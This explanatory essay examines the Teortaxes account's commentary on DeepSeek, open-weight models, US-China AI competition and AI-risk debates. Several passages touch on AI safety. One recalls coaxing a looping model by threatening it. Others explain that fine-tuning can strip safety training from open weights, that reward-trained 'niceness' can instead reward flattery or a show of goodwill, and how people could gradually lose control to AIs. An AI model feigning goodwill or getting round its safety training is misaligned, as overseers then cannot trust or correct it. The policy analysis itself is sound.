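# Teortaxes on open-weight AI, Chinese labs and the politics of AI risk

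## Who is Teortaxes, and why do people in AI read the account?

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous account on X that comments on artificial intelligence, especially on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds large language models. Teortaxes says he or she has followed DeepSeek since 2023, the year the company began, well before its R1 model made headlines worldwide in January 2025. Teortaxes defends the open release of AI models and argues against the view that AI will probably destroy humanity, American limits on chip sales to China, and the idea that the two countries must race each other.

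The account's profile describes the real race in AI as "humans and AGIs vs ape power centralization". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. "Ape" reads as a dig at humans as primates who squabble over rank, and "power centralization" means control gathering in a few hands. The slogan puts people and AIs on the same side, against anyone, American or Chinese, who would use the technology to rule the rest. Teortaxes rejects both the usual idea of an AI race between the United States and China and the picture of humans against machines that people who fear AI often have. The same worry about concentrated power recurs throughout the account's case for open models.

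### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and then went into finance. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, uses AI to predict market trends and help choose investments. It was founded in 2015 and was the first fund of its kind in China to raise more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, though the figure later fell to around $8 billion. DeepSeek grew out of Fire-Flyer, a High-Flyer research branch that built the fund's own supercomputers to analyse financial data. Ma (2025) reported in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* that Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021.

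In May 2023 High-Flyer moved its work on large models into a separate organisation called DeepSeek. That month, Lily Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that the new lab was aiming for human-level AI, not just a replica of ChatGPT. Yu interviewed Liang, the founder, again in July 2024, and much of what English-speaking readers know about his thinking comes from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of that conversation. Liang said then that the company had no short-term plans to raise money, since High-Flyer paid for everything. But in October 2026 TMTPost's *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化* ("When DeepSeek becomes a subculture") described Chinese feeds full of the news that DeepSeek had closed a new funding round of 100 billion yuan. The article is about young Chinese fans who draw the company's whale logo as a cartoon character. Teortaxes and its circle on X also call the company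 "the Whale".

### What "open weights" means

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model has open weights if its developer publishes that list. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately and train it further for a new purpose, and the developer cannot take it back. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send their questions there.

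Open source is a stricter standard than open weights, although companies often use the two terms interchangeably. In *How Open is DeepSeek?*, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) assessed the company for the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose. DeepSeek publishes the weights of both its raw models and its finished chat models, and its technical reports describe the architecture in considerable detail. It withholds the training data and most of the training code, so outsiders can use and alter a DeepSeek model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. Blankvoort and Dingemanse placed it in the middle of their index, slightly more open than Meta's Llama models and far less open than OLMo, a model from the American research institute Ai2, which sets the standard for openness. They suspected that DeepSeek keeps its data secret deliberately,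 because if careful data selection is its real advantage, it can give away nearly everything else without losing that advantage.

Liang told Yu that the reason was cultural: DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and it earns the respect of other engineers. A secret method gives only a temporary lead, Liang said, so the lasting asset is the team. Liang also promised that DeepSeek would not go closed, and so far the company has mostly kept to that. The programmer Simon Willison, whose weblog tracks model releases, noted that the weights of two of DeepSeek's 2026 models, V4 Pro in April and a version of V4 Flash in July, were public. An August update to V4 Pro appeared only as a paid service, and Willison could not confirm at the time whether its weights would be released.

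### DeepSeek-V2 and the price war

DeepSeek built its first general models in a fairly standard way, training them on a large, heavily filtered scrape of the public internet and then tuning them for conversation. It claimed that the largest beat Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model at the time, across a range of tests. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, an early DeepSeek model dated 2 November 2023 scores 77. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* gives the model that DeepSeek released six months later, on 7 May 2024, a score of 121. That score put it fifth among the 54 models Epoch AI tracked at the time, level with Meta's Llama 3 70B.

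So V2 was good without being the best. Its cost was what surprised people, and the saving came from two changes to the design.

One was a mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every parameter is used to process every token (a word or piece of a word). V2 splits much of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The division of labour among experts emerges in training and rarely follows subjects such as law or chemistry, though people often describe them as specialists in such subjects. V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them, or about 9 percent, for a given token. The company's previous large model had 67 billion and used them all. V2 could store far more than that model while doing less than a third as much arithmetic per token, but it needed enough memory to hold all its parameters.

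The other change dealt with memory. A language model writes one token at a time, using a process called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. To avoid repeating work, it stores a "key" for each earlier token, used to judge the token's relevance, and a "value", which carries its content, for each of the many attention heads in each layer. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it soon limits how many people one chip can serve. V2's "multi-head latent attention" stores a short compressed vector for each token in each layer and computes the keys and values for all the heads from it. The model learns how to compress during training, so it can keep the information attention uses and drop the rest.

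Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *DeepSeek-V2*, reported from DeepSeek's paper that V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, needed 93.3 percent less cache, and generated text 5.76 times as fast. According to ChinaTalk's translation, the new attention uses 5 to 13 percent of the memory that standard attention needs. This agrees only roughly with the cache figure, which compares V2 with the earlier model.

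Liang said the idea for the compressed attention came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs evolved and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had remarked that DeepSeek must have hired "inscrutable wizards". Liang replied that it had hired only recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. In *Import AI 372*, a newsletter published the week after the release, Clark (2024) predicted that Chinese models would become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones. He reported close scores on a mathematics test, 43.6 percent for V2 and 42.2 percent for Llama 3 70B.

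DeepSeek priced V2 at one yuan per million tokens. Yu put that at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Chinese commentators named the company "the Pinduoduo of AI" after a discount shopping site. Five days later a rival startup, Zhipu, cut the price of an entry-level model. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, claimed to be surprised, saying that DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small margin, while the large companies had much higher costs and were selling at a loss to keep users. Liang had an interest in presenting the low price as an engineering achievement.

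Teortaxes says it was watching throughout this period, but the writers who quote it cite no dated posts from 2023 or from the weeks around V2's release. Later posts show that it had used V2-generation models. In December 2024 it recalled that V2.5, an update of V2, would get stuck repeating itself, and that threatening the model with "toppling CCP or whatever" sometimes made it stop.

### What readers take from it

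That recollection comes from Mowshowitz (2024), in *Deekseek v3 the six million dollar model*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long surveys of AI news, worries about catastrophic risk from AI and favours strong controls on chip exports to China. Mowshowitz and Teortaxes therefore disagree on most policy questions, but Mowshowitz still quotes the account at length. In January 2025 Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* adopted Teortaxes's explanation that the R1 model lacked some ordinary features because DeepSeek had been too short of computing power to get to them, though they were easy to add. Nathan Lambert, who works on OLMo at Ai2, added a correction to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* and thanked Teortaxes for pointing out a caveat about costs in DeepSeek's own paper. The essayist Gwern, whose *‘DeepSeek’ directory* is mostly a list of technical papers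 and long articles, included two entries under the account's handle.

All of them were using Teortaxes as a technical reader, someone who knows the papers closely and has spent many hours with the models. For example, in the last days of 2024, DeepSeek's newly released V3, the successor to V2, came only 22nd on AidanBench, a test by the engineer Aidan McLau of whether a model can keep producing different answers that still make sense. Teortaxes partly blamed the test, arguing that it combines several qualities into one number, so a repetitive model does badly however well it follows instructions. But Teortaxes also wrote that "All DeepSeeks are *very repetitive*" and called this a huge defect, explaining that the model starts each new attempt by copying the last one, which limits its options even when a solution is in sight. Teortaxes wondered whether the cause might be the compressed attention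 introduced with V2 or DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, but thought it more likely that DeepSeek's final training was weaker than that of Western labs. Teortaxes added that if McLau published separate scores for coherence and novelty and V3 did badly on both, the account's hypothesis was probably bogus.

Mowshowitz accepted the diagnosis but argued that the test had therefore found a real weakness. He added that a model that plays safe in this way may look better than it is on ordinary benchmarks, which reward one correct answer. The same article includes more direct evidence against Teortaxes, whose impression was that V3 followed instructions about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A user named Anton had tested instruction-following with about 10,000 short prompts, and V3 scored 51.7 percent, below both Sonnet at 64.9 and Llama 3.3 70B at 59. One private test does not settle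 the question, but Teortaxes had offered only an impression.

Teortaxes plainly wants DeepSeek to do well, and so do the people it talks to. In mid-2025 a user called Gallabytes, addressing fellow fans ("we all stan deepseek here"), said that the newest version of R1 now sounded like Google's Gemini. Gallabytes took this as a sign of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which DeepSeek had denied doing with the original R1. Teortaxes replied that the claim was "sound", because Gemini's reasoning had been open for anyone to copy, and that distillation probably explained some of the improvement but not all. *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) includes the exchange. Teortaxes added that it was reasonable to feel disappointed but not to despair. The account is a supporter that admits bad results, which makes it more useful to outsiders than one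 that explains them away.

There is less evidence of the account's work translating Chinese material. Such translation is clearly needed, since both of Yu's interviews with Liang reached English readers only because somebody translated them. But the posts Mowshowitz quotes draw on DeepSeek's English-language papers and on long use of the models, and none of them is a translation.

Teortaxes is also a polemicist, and the polemical posts are the hardest to use as evidence. They are short, full of slang and often ironic, and many survive only in another writer's selection, without the surrounding thread. In the same weeks of 2025, a developer called xjdr declared that the new R1 put a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, in everyone's home. But in Epoch AI's tests, the model scored 33 percent on a benchmark of real software repairs, well below Claude 4. Teortaxes linked to the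 results and asked, "what is the cope for this?" A cope is a consoling excuse, so the post could be read as mocking DeepSeek's admirers. Moments later, though, Teortaxes tried to find such an excuse, suggesting that the standard software Epoch AI had used to run the model might not suit it.

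## How well has the account read DeepSeek and other Chinese labs?

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Like V2 it is a mixture of experts, but nearly three times the size, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and published the bill. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

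2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Nearly all of this went on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on its 2,048-chip cluster. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3 model, which was weaker than V3.

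The $5.576 million is the rent for one successful training run. It excludes salaries, chip purchases, and the smaller runs in which DeepSeek tried out designs and data. DeepSeek states in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number did not mention this. Nathan Lambert warned readers about the figure in Interconnects, writing that "the cited numbers are not yet true", which could be taken to mean that DeepSeek had misled people. After Teortaxes pointed to the caveat, Lambert added a correction in which he quoted it and explained that his complaint was mostly about the public's reaction.

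The correction cleared DeepSeek of hiding something, but it did not mean V3 was cheap to develop. Lambert guessed that the experiments before the final run had used two to four times as much compute as the run itself. The paper listed 139 technical authors, and Lambert estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gave higher estimates. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. This is compatible with DeepSeek's own number, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for two months.

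### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek started from V3 and a small set of worked examples, then gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model attempted each problem several times, and a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) adjusted it towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score depended on whether the answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, except to check that it didn't mix languages. During this training the model learned to think for longer and to go back over its own mistakes.

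OpenAI had announced o1, the first well-known model of this kind, only four months earlier. It charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output. R1 cost about $2.19 for the same amount, and users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI kept o1's hidden.

Investors reacted a week later, after DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of the iPhone download chart. When Mowshowitz wrote about the fall on 27 January, Nvidia's shares were down 11 percent and the Nasdaq was down 2.5 percent. Many people had concluded from the $5.6 million figure, by then a month old, that AI would need far fewer chips. Patel and colleagues replied four days later that DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for H100s and so raising their price.

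Others decided that DeepSeek must be lying. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Teortaxes called this a "conspiracy theory" and predicted that technically literate people would come to see those who spread it as frauds. The account cited an outside estimate of V3's training compute and concluded, "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us". None of the posts that Mowshowitz quotes from those days discusses share prices.

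A rough calculation supports the first half of that sentence. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. A competent team could manage that without secret chips, since it is about a third of an H800's theoretical peak at 16-bit precision, and part of the training ran in a faster 8-bit format.

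Teortaxes was right about the training run, but the second half is much weaker, even allowing for a joke, and shows too much trust in the company. Mowshowitz called it "uncharacteristically naive", since AI companies do lie and false claims about AI seldom ruin anyone's reputation. Patel and colleagues also rejected the story of 50,000 H100s, but they thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 of them, along with 10,000 H800s and a growing number of the weaker H20s. In 2026 Liang reportedly told investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

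The account was more sober about R1's quality than many admirers. It agreed that o1 was "clearly substantially ahead" and that o1 Pro, a costlier version, was further ahead still. It pointed to R1's weakness in long back-and-forth work, where the model would treat its own earlier words as the user's. Patel and colleagues reached a similar view from the benchmarks. They wrote that R1 matched o1 at reasoning but was worse in many cases, and that DeepSeek had not reported the tests on which R1 trailed.

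Teortaxes also thought Liang might urgently need "1000 more engineers", "not geniuses and wizards", as well as more chips. This kind of reinforcement learning uses up problems with checkable answers, and people have to write many of them and filter out the bad ones. DeepSeek had about 150 employees at the time.

### The forecasts of January 2025

Most of the account's dated predictions come from one series of posts, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*. Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek had "cracked the code" and that a strong base model and a decent version of GRPO were "the whole recipe", with no ceiling in sight. According to Teortaxes, the remaining step was to build a cluster of 32,000 nodes and run it.

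| Forecast, January 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "very smart V3.5 soon" | DeepSeek updated V3 as far as V3.2, then went to V4 in April 2026 | Wrong as worded, though better versions of V3 did follow |
| Then a "very polished R2" | An updated R1 in May 2025, but no reported R2; V4 includes reasoning | Wrong |
| A model as good as OpenAI's o3 "in a month if they had the compute" | DeepSeek remained short of compute | No verdict, because the condition never held |
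| "Unlimited context" as the highest priority for V4 | V4 can take in 1 million tokens at once | Right about the direction; the ranking is unknown |
| A Communist Party that is "blind to this and will remain blind" | A state fund lined up to invest; Xi Jinping praised open source | Wrong about attention, disputed about understanding |

The misses on V3.5 and R2 are partly a matter of naming, because Teortaxes expected DeepSeek to keep separate lines for general and reasoning models, and DeepSeek merged them. But Teortaxes's "soon" also suggested a faster pace than DeepSeek kept. Fifteen months passed between R1 and V4, and in 2026 Liang was still describing large DeepSeek-owned clusters as a future plan.

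The account's best forecast was about context, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Teortaxes thought that DeepSeek could in theory serve R1 with 128,000 tokens. V4's limit is about eight times that, according to TokenFeed's *DeepSeek V4 Closes the Gap One Trillion Parameters at a Time*. A million tokens is not unlimited. Rival labs were also extending context, so the forecast did not require much inside knowledge.

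Mowshowitz objected to the o3 claim when it was made. He argued that more compute would surely help, but that methods that look as if they will scale forever have a "track record of working right up until it doesn't". Liang's later remarks support that objection, since they suggest that the recipe of January 2025 was incomplete. In 2026 Liang told investors that AI still could not keep learning after training, that the next generation of models must be able to, and that nobody in the world had found a good way to make this possible.

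More people shared the forecast about the Communist Party. Mowshowitz also thought the Party was "asleep at the wheel". By July 2026 it was at least paying attention to AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Beijing may not expect from AI what Teortaxes does. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded that month, Aqib Zakaria argued that Chinese officials treat AI as a normal technology, like the internet, to be spread widely and secured sensibly. He saw no government system for identifying dangerous models before their release. A colleague, Irene Zhang, doubted that officials were so ignorant, since the internet regulator is probably in close touch with the labs. If Zakaria is right, a charitable reader could say that the Party understood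 DeepSeek but underestimated AI.

### What Liang wants

In the posts that Mowshowitz and Lambert quote, Teortaxes does not set out a view of what drives Liang, but implies that DeepSeek is honest about its work and follows its own aims, and that the Party neither directs nor understands it. Much better evidence on this became available in 2026.

Liang spoke to investors for four hours, apparently in May, and his remarks leaked in July. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"; elsewhere, 2026), from a Chinese outlet, collects 52 of them and warns that some of the wording is approximate. Liang said that products were a by-product on the road to AGI, and that he would "definitely achieve AGI" as long as he could "keep the team stable." He also said that DeepSeek wanted only a reasonable profit. Staff cheered in the company chat when it cut one model's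 price to a quarter.

Liang also expected to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. This fits the 2024 promise not to go closed, but an expectation is weaker than a promise, and the reasons were not all idealistic. Liang described openness as giving something up to get something better: staff feel proud, the company holds together, and other engineers are pleased. Another part of the argument has been summarised as openness being the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, so a much larger DeepSeek might choose differently.

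Openness has not stopped DeepSeek from earning money, either. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that its largest source of income is businesses paying to use its models, and that Liang talked of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from them this year. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that it would take in $562,027 a day, at a profit margin of 545 percent, if it billed all its traffic at R1's prices. Its actual revenue was much lower, because the website and app were free, V3 cost less and users got off-peak discounts. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had guessed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain users.

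The culture Liang described fits poorly with Teortaxes's recommendation of a thousand extra engineers. Liang said that researchers rarely work overtime and that assigned tasks should take up no more than half their time. They spend the rest on whatever interests them, if there is compute for it. He said good ideas come from idle curiosity, which pressure destroys. ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours.

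Liang was talking to people he wanted money from, so the remarks are partly a sales pitch. But a founder who only wanted to please investors would be unlikely to tell them that full commercialisation was far off. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Liang suspended a second round of fundraising in response to the leak, which also suggests that he did not mean the remarks for the public.

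The funding makes it harder to see DeepSeek as a company outside the state's view. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed chip investor known as the "Big Fund", was due to join Alibaba and Tencent in a round of 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang would keep control. TMTPost reported that the second round resumed after the pause and had raised 105.5 billion yuan by November, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

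State-backed money does not prove that the state controls DeepSeek. In ChinaTalk's reading, Liang dislikes being a national champion but has partly accepted the role, and speaks of a "historic mission" to free China from its dependence on foreign hardware. Liang also told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. Teortaxes was fairly accurate in describing Liang as an independent founder, but not in describing the Party as oblivious.

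Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek employee, has described the company's purpose in terms very close to the account's own. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's arithmetic run fast on a chip. On 13 September 2026 he published a personal blog post that spread widely in China, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu imagined two futures. In one, AI makes everybody better off. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority and everyone else makes do with weak versions. He wrote that he had joined DeepSeek and stayed because cheap, open models might steer the world away from the second future. He was especially afraid of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

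Teortaxes expresses the same fear of concentrated power in its profile, but Liu's tone is bleaker. He expected AI to match his own work within a year, and said he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same systems without him. Zhang found the comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it, so the post is good evidence of Liu's beliefs but weaker evidence of company policy.

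### Qwen, Kimi and the size of the gap

Named writers quote Teortaxes mostly on DeepSeek. None of the posts they quote assesses Alibaba's open Qwen models or the Kimi models from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. The account's dated forecasts of Chinese labs catching up are also about DeepSeek, and the most specific is the conditional one about o3.

By 2026 that focus left out comparable models from other Chinese labs. DeepSeek released V4 in April, in a large version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and a smaller one called Flash. V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored about as well on most public benchmarks.

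DeepSeek's own paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations found this roughly in line with other estimates of a seven-month American lead, and thought the lead might be growing as American companies used AI to speed up their research. Thorbecke reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged V4 about eight months behind and falling further behind. But State of AI reported that Stanford's AI Index for the same year concluded the gap had effectively closed.

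These answers differ partly because "the gap" can mean several things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader performed as well as the follower does now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is speeding up, the forward-looking gap can be much longer. Both gaps also vary by subject, so a lab can catch up in coding and still trail in everything else.

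Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in mid-July 2026, shows the difference. Scientific American reported that on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 in April, so the backward-looking gap was about three months by Moonshot's figures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed more in its headline than in its text, which noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger systems on the way. GPT-6 has since come out, so using the July comparison to describe December would overstate K3's relative standing.

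The gap looked wider in hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, placed K3 below that level, though Zakaria thought K3's release had ended the belief that the United States was steadily extending its lead.

The longer trend better supports the view that Chinese labs can catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compared models across several eras, each beginning when an advance put a closed lab ahead. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Teortaxes saw sooner than most that a capable team can quickly copy a method once it works, and R1's arrival four months after o1 was an early example.

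Liang similarly told investors that the main difference from the United States was access to resources, not know-how. Moonshot's experience with K3 supports this. Three days after announcing the model, the company had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

But some of the Chinese labs' know-how may come from American models. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling American models by training on millions of exchanges with them. Teortaxes had accepted in 2025 that distillation probably explained part of R1's improvement. A lab that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader at low cost, but it will struggle to take the lead, because someone else has to build the better model first.

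## Why does the account defend open weights and reject AI-doom arguments?

A lab that stays a few months behind the leaders can still change who controls AI if it publishes its weights, and control is what the account's profile is about. None of the posts that other writers quote sets out a full defence of open weights, but together they supply the parts of one:

1. The main danger from AI is that a few people will control it. Teortaxes asserts this in its profile, with the slogan against "ape power centralization", and gives no argument there.
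2. People and AGIs can be on the same side. The slogan assumes this too, and the account came closest to arguing for it in a short exchange in January 2025 about making models "very nice".
3. Other labs can copy a strong model's abilities once they know the method. Teortaxes argued for this in the same month, when it read DeepSeek's R1 paper as "the whole recipe" for a reasoning model.
4. Cheap access for many people is good. Teortaxes has implied this more than said it, for example by calling R1 fun and by reporting that a hosting company was selling overnight use of it at a discount.

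Teortaxes concludes that developers should publish the weights of strong models so that no small group can keep them for itself. The account gives evidence only for the claim about copying, and it used that claim to predict DeepSeek's progress rather than to defend openness.

The conclusion also depends on whether publishing weights spreads power, and hardware limits how far it does. A model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. In January 2025 Awni Hannun, an engineer whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On DeepSeek's r1*, ran R1 on two Apple desktop computers by compressing each of its 671 billion parameters to about four bits. At that compression, R1 takes up roughly 335 gigabytes. Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary home machine has. Most people will therefore use the largest open models through a hosting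 company. They still benefit because many companies can host the same model, and no single company can take it away from everyone.

Chinese censorship gives some support to the worry about central control. DeepSeek's own chatbot would start to answer a question about Tiananmen Square and then delete what it had written. Kevin Xu ran an open DeepSeek model locally, found that it did not censor itself, and concluded that the censorship happened on the company's servers. David Finsterwalder disagreed because he had got many refusals from the smaller models released alongside R1. Mowshowitz thought that the models have some bias but that most of the censorship comes from a separate layer on top. If so, people who download the weights escape much of the Party's control over the answers.

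Other people have stated the argument from concentrated power more fully than Teortaxes has. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, gave it as his reason for staying at the company. Scott Alexander made a version of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. Alexander is a leading writer among the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, many of whom think advanced AI could kill everyone. He argued that only an open model can truly belong to its user, because a company that rents out a closed model sets the rules for its use. If the economy comes to run on AI, he wrote, that difference could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs".

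### The exchange with Zack Davis

Many supporters of open weights do not expect AI to become much more powerful than it is now. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made this point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). These supporters can treat an open model as an ordinary tool. Teortaxes saw no limit to DeepSeek's method and talks about AGIs as future allies, so it cannot take that view and needs some reason to think that very capable AIs will treat people well.

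The account's clearest attempt at one came in January 2025, after it proposed a new way to train models. R1 had learned largely from single problems with checkable answers. Working with a person is different, because people add details, object and change their minds. Training a model for this by reinforcement learning requires someone to play the user in an enormous number of conversations, and people are too slow and expensive to do it.

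Teortaxes suggested using a second model, a "DeepSeek-Prompter", to set tasks for a "DeepSeek-Solver" and repeatedly prompt it. The solver would reply and use software tools that could return their results later in the conversation. Teortaxes hoped this would also stop R1 from mistaking its own words for the user's, because a model dealing with a separate partner would have to develop an "ego boundary". Teortaxes also predicted that "RLHF dies in 2025", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer.

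Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, asked what would happen to safety with humans out of the training loop, and added that one need not be "an ideological doomer" to worry. Davis also asked whether there was a plan for alignment, meaning a way to make the models pursue the goals people intend, or a case that faithful chains of thought would make alignment easy. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out. If it is faithful, it shows how the model really reached its answer, so people could read it and catch a model planning something harmful.

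Teortaxes replied that both models should be "incentivized to be very nice", and that the rest would be "mostly smooth sailing". The account then added, "might be harder than I put it."

The reply did not address the more promising of Davis's two suggestions. DeepSeek had barely graded R1's reasoning, so training had done little to encourage the model to disguise it. A defender of DeepSeek could have built an argument on that.

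Mowshowitz laughed at the concession and agreed with it. He thought two-model training was worth trying and did not claim that alignment was impossible, but he said that making both models "nice" would not be enough. He didn't explain why at that point, but elsewhere in the article he noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 to be helpful and harmless but had apparently left out honesty. He doubted that helpfulness and harmlessness would carry over to unfamiliar situations, or last if models trained their own successors. He also saw no natural place to put people back into this kind of training without disrupting it.

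Niceness is also much harder to score than mathematics. A program can check a sum, but scoring the niceness of a reply requires some model or rule, and training will reinforce whatever gets a high score, including flattery or a convincing show of goodwill. The Prompter and the Solver would be trained on the same scores, so they would tend to share the same errors, and no human would be in the conversation to notice.

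In the same run of posts, Teortaxes described the new reasoning models as "very alien" and "pretty confused", though more humanlike than earlier assistants. This is an odd way to describe an ally, and it suggests that the account does not think models are friendly automatically, and that its optimism depends on training to make them friendly.

Teortaxes's documented disagreements with rationalists are with Davis and with Mowshowitz, who also posts on LessWrong. None of the writers who quote the account describes a dispute between it and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

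### Mowshowitz's case against open weights

Mowshowitz thought society would probably muddle through the release of R1 itself, but in the same article he objected to publishing ever stronger models.

Mowshowitz started from the fact that a release is permanent, which Teortaxes does not dispute in any quoted post. People who download a model can also remove its safety training. A model's refusals come from the same parameters as the rest of its behavior, so anyone with the parameters can train it a little further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Mowshowitz called this trivial and said that no known alignment technique survives it. If he is right, this undermines the account's own proposal, because even if DeepSeek made the Solver thoroughly nice, anyone who downloaded it could train the niceness out. The quoted posts do not answer this objection.

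To gauge the cost of improving a model that somebody else has published, Mowshowitz relied on a rough estimate by Anthropic's Claude that DeepSeek had spent $2 million to $3 million on compute to turn V3 into R1. At that price, a developer who publishes a base model has in effect also published a reasoning model and a version that refuses nothing, so testing only the base model would understate the risk of releasing it.

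Teortaxes accepts the technical half of this argument. The "whole recipe" it described needed little beyond a strong base model, and it welcomed the news without discussing the danger. Alexander is less worried because he thinks people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a few million dollars could add reasoning to V3 but would not have paid for keeping up with the frontier.

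The last step goes directly against the account's slogan. Mowshowitz granted that spreading power empowers people as long as they are the most capable actors, but argued that once AIs are more capable, it empowers the AIs instead. Businesses and governments would have to hand over more decisions to AIs or lose to rivals that did. They would also give their AIs more freedom, because a freer AI gets better results. People could lose control this way without anyone wanting it, and if the strongest models were public, nobody could stop the process.

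Teortaxes's slogan rejects the assumption that people and AIs are rivals, but it isn't an argument. The account would need to show either that AIs will stay on good terms with people under that kind of competition, or that a world with a few controllers would be worse. It doesn't try to show either in the quoted posts.

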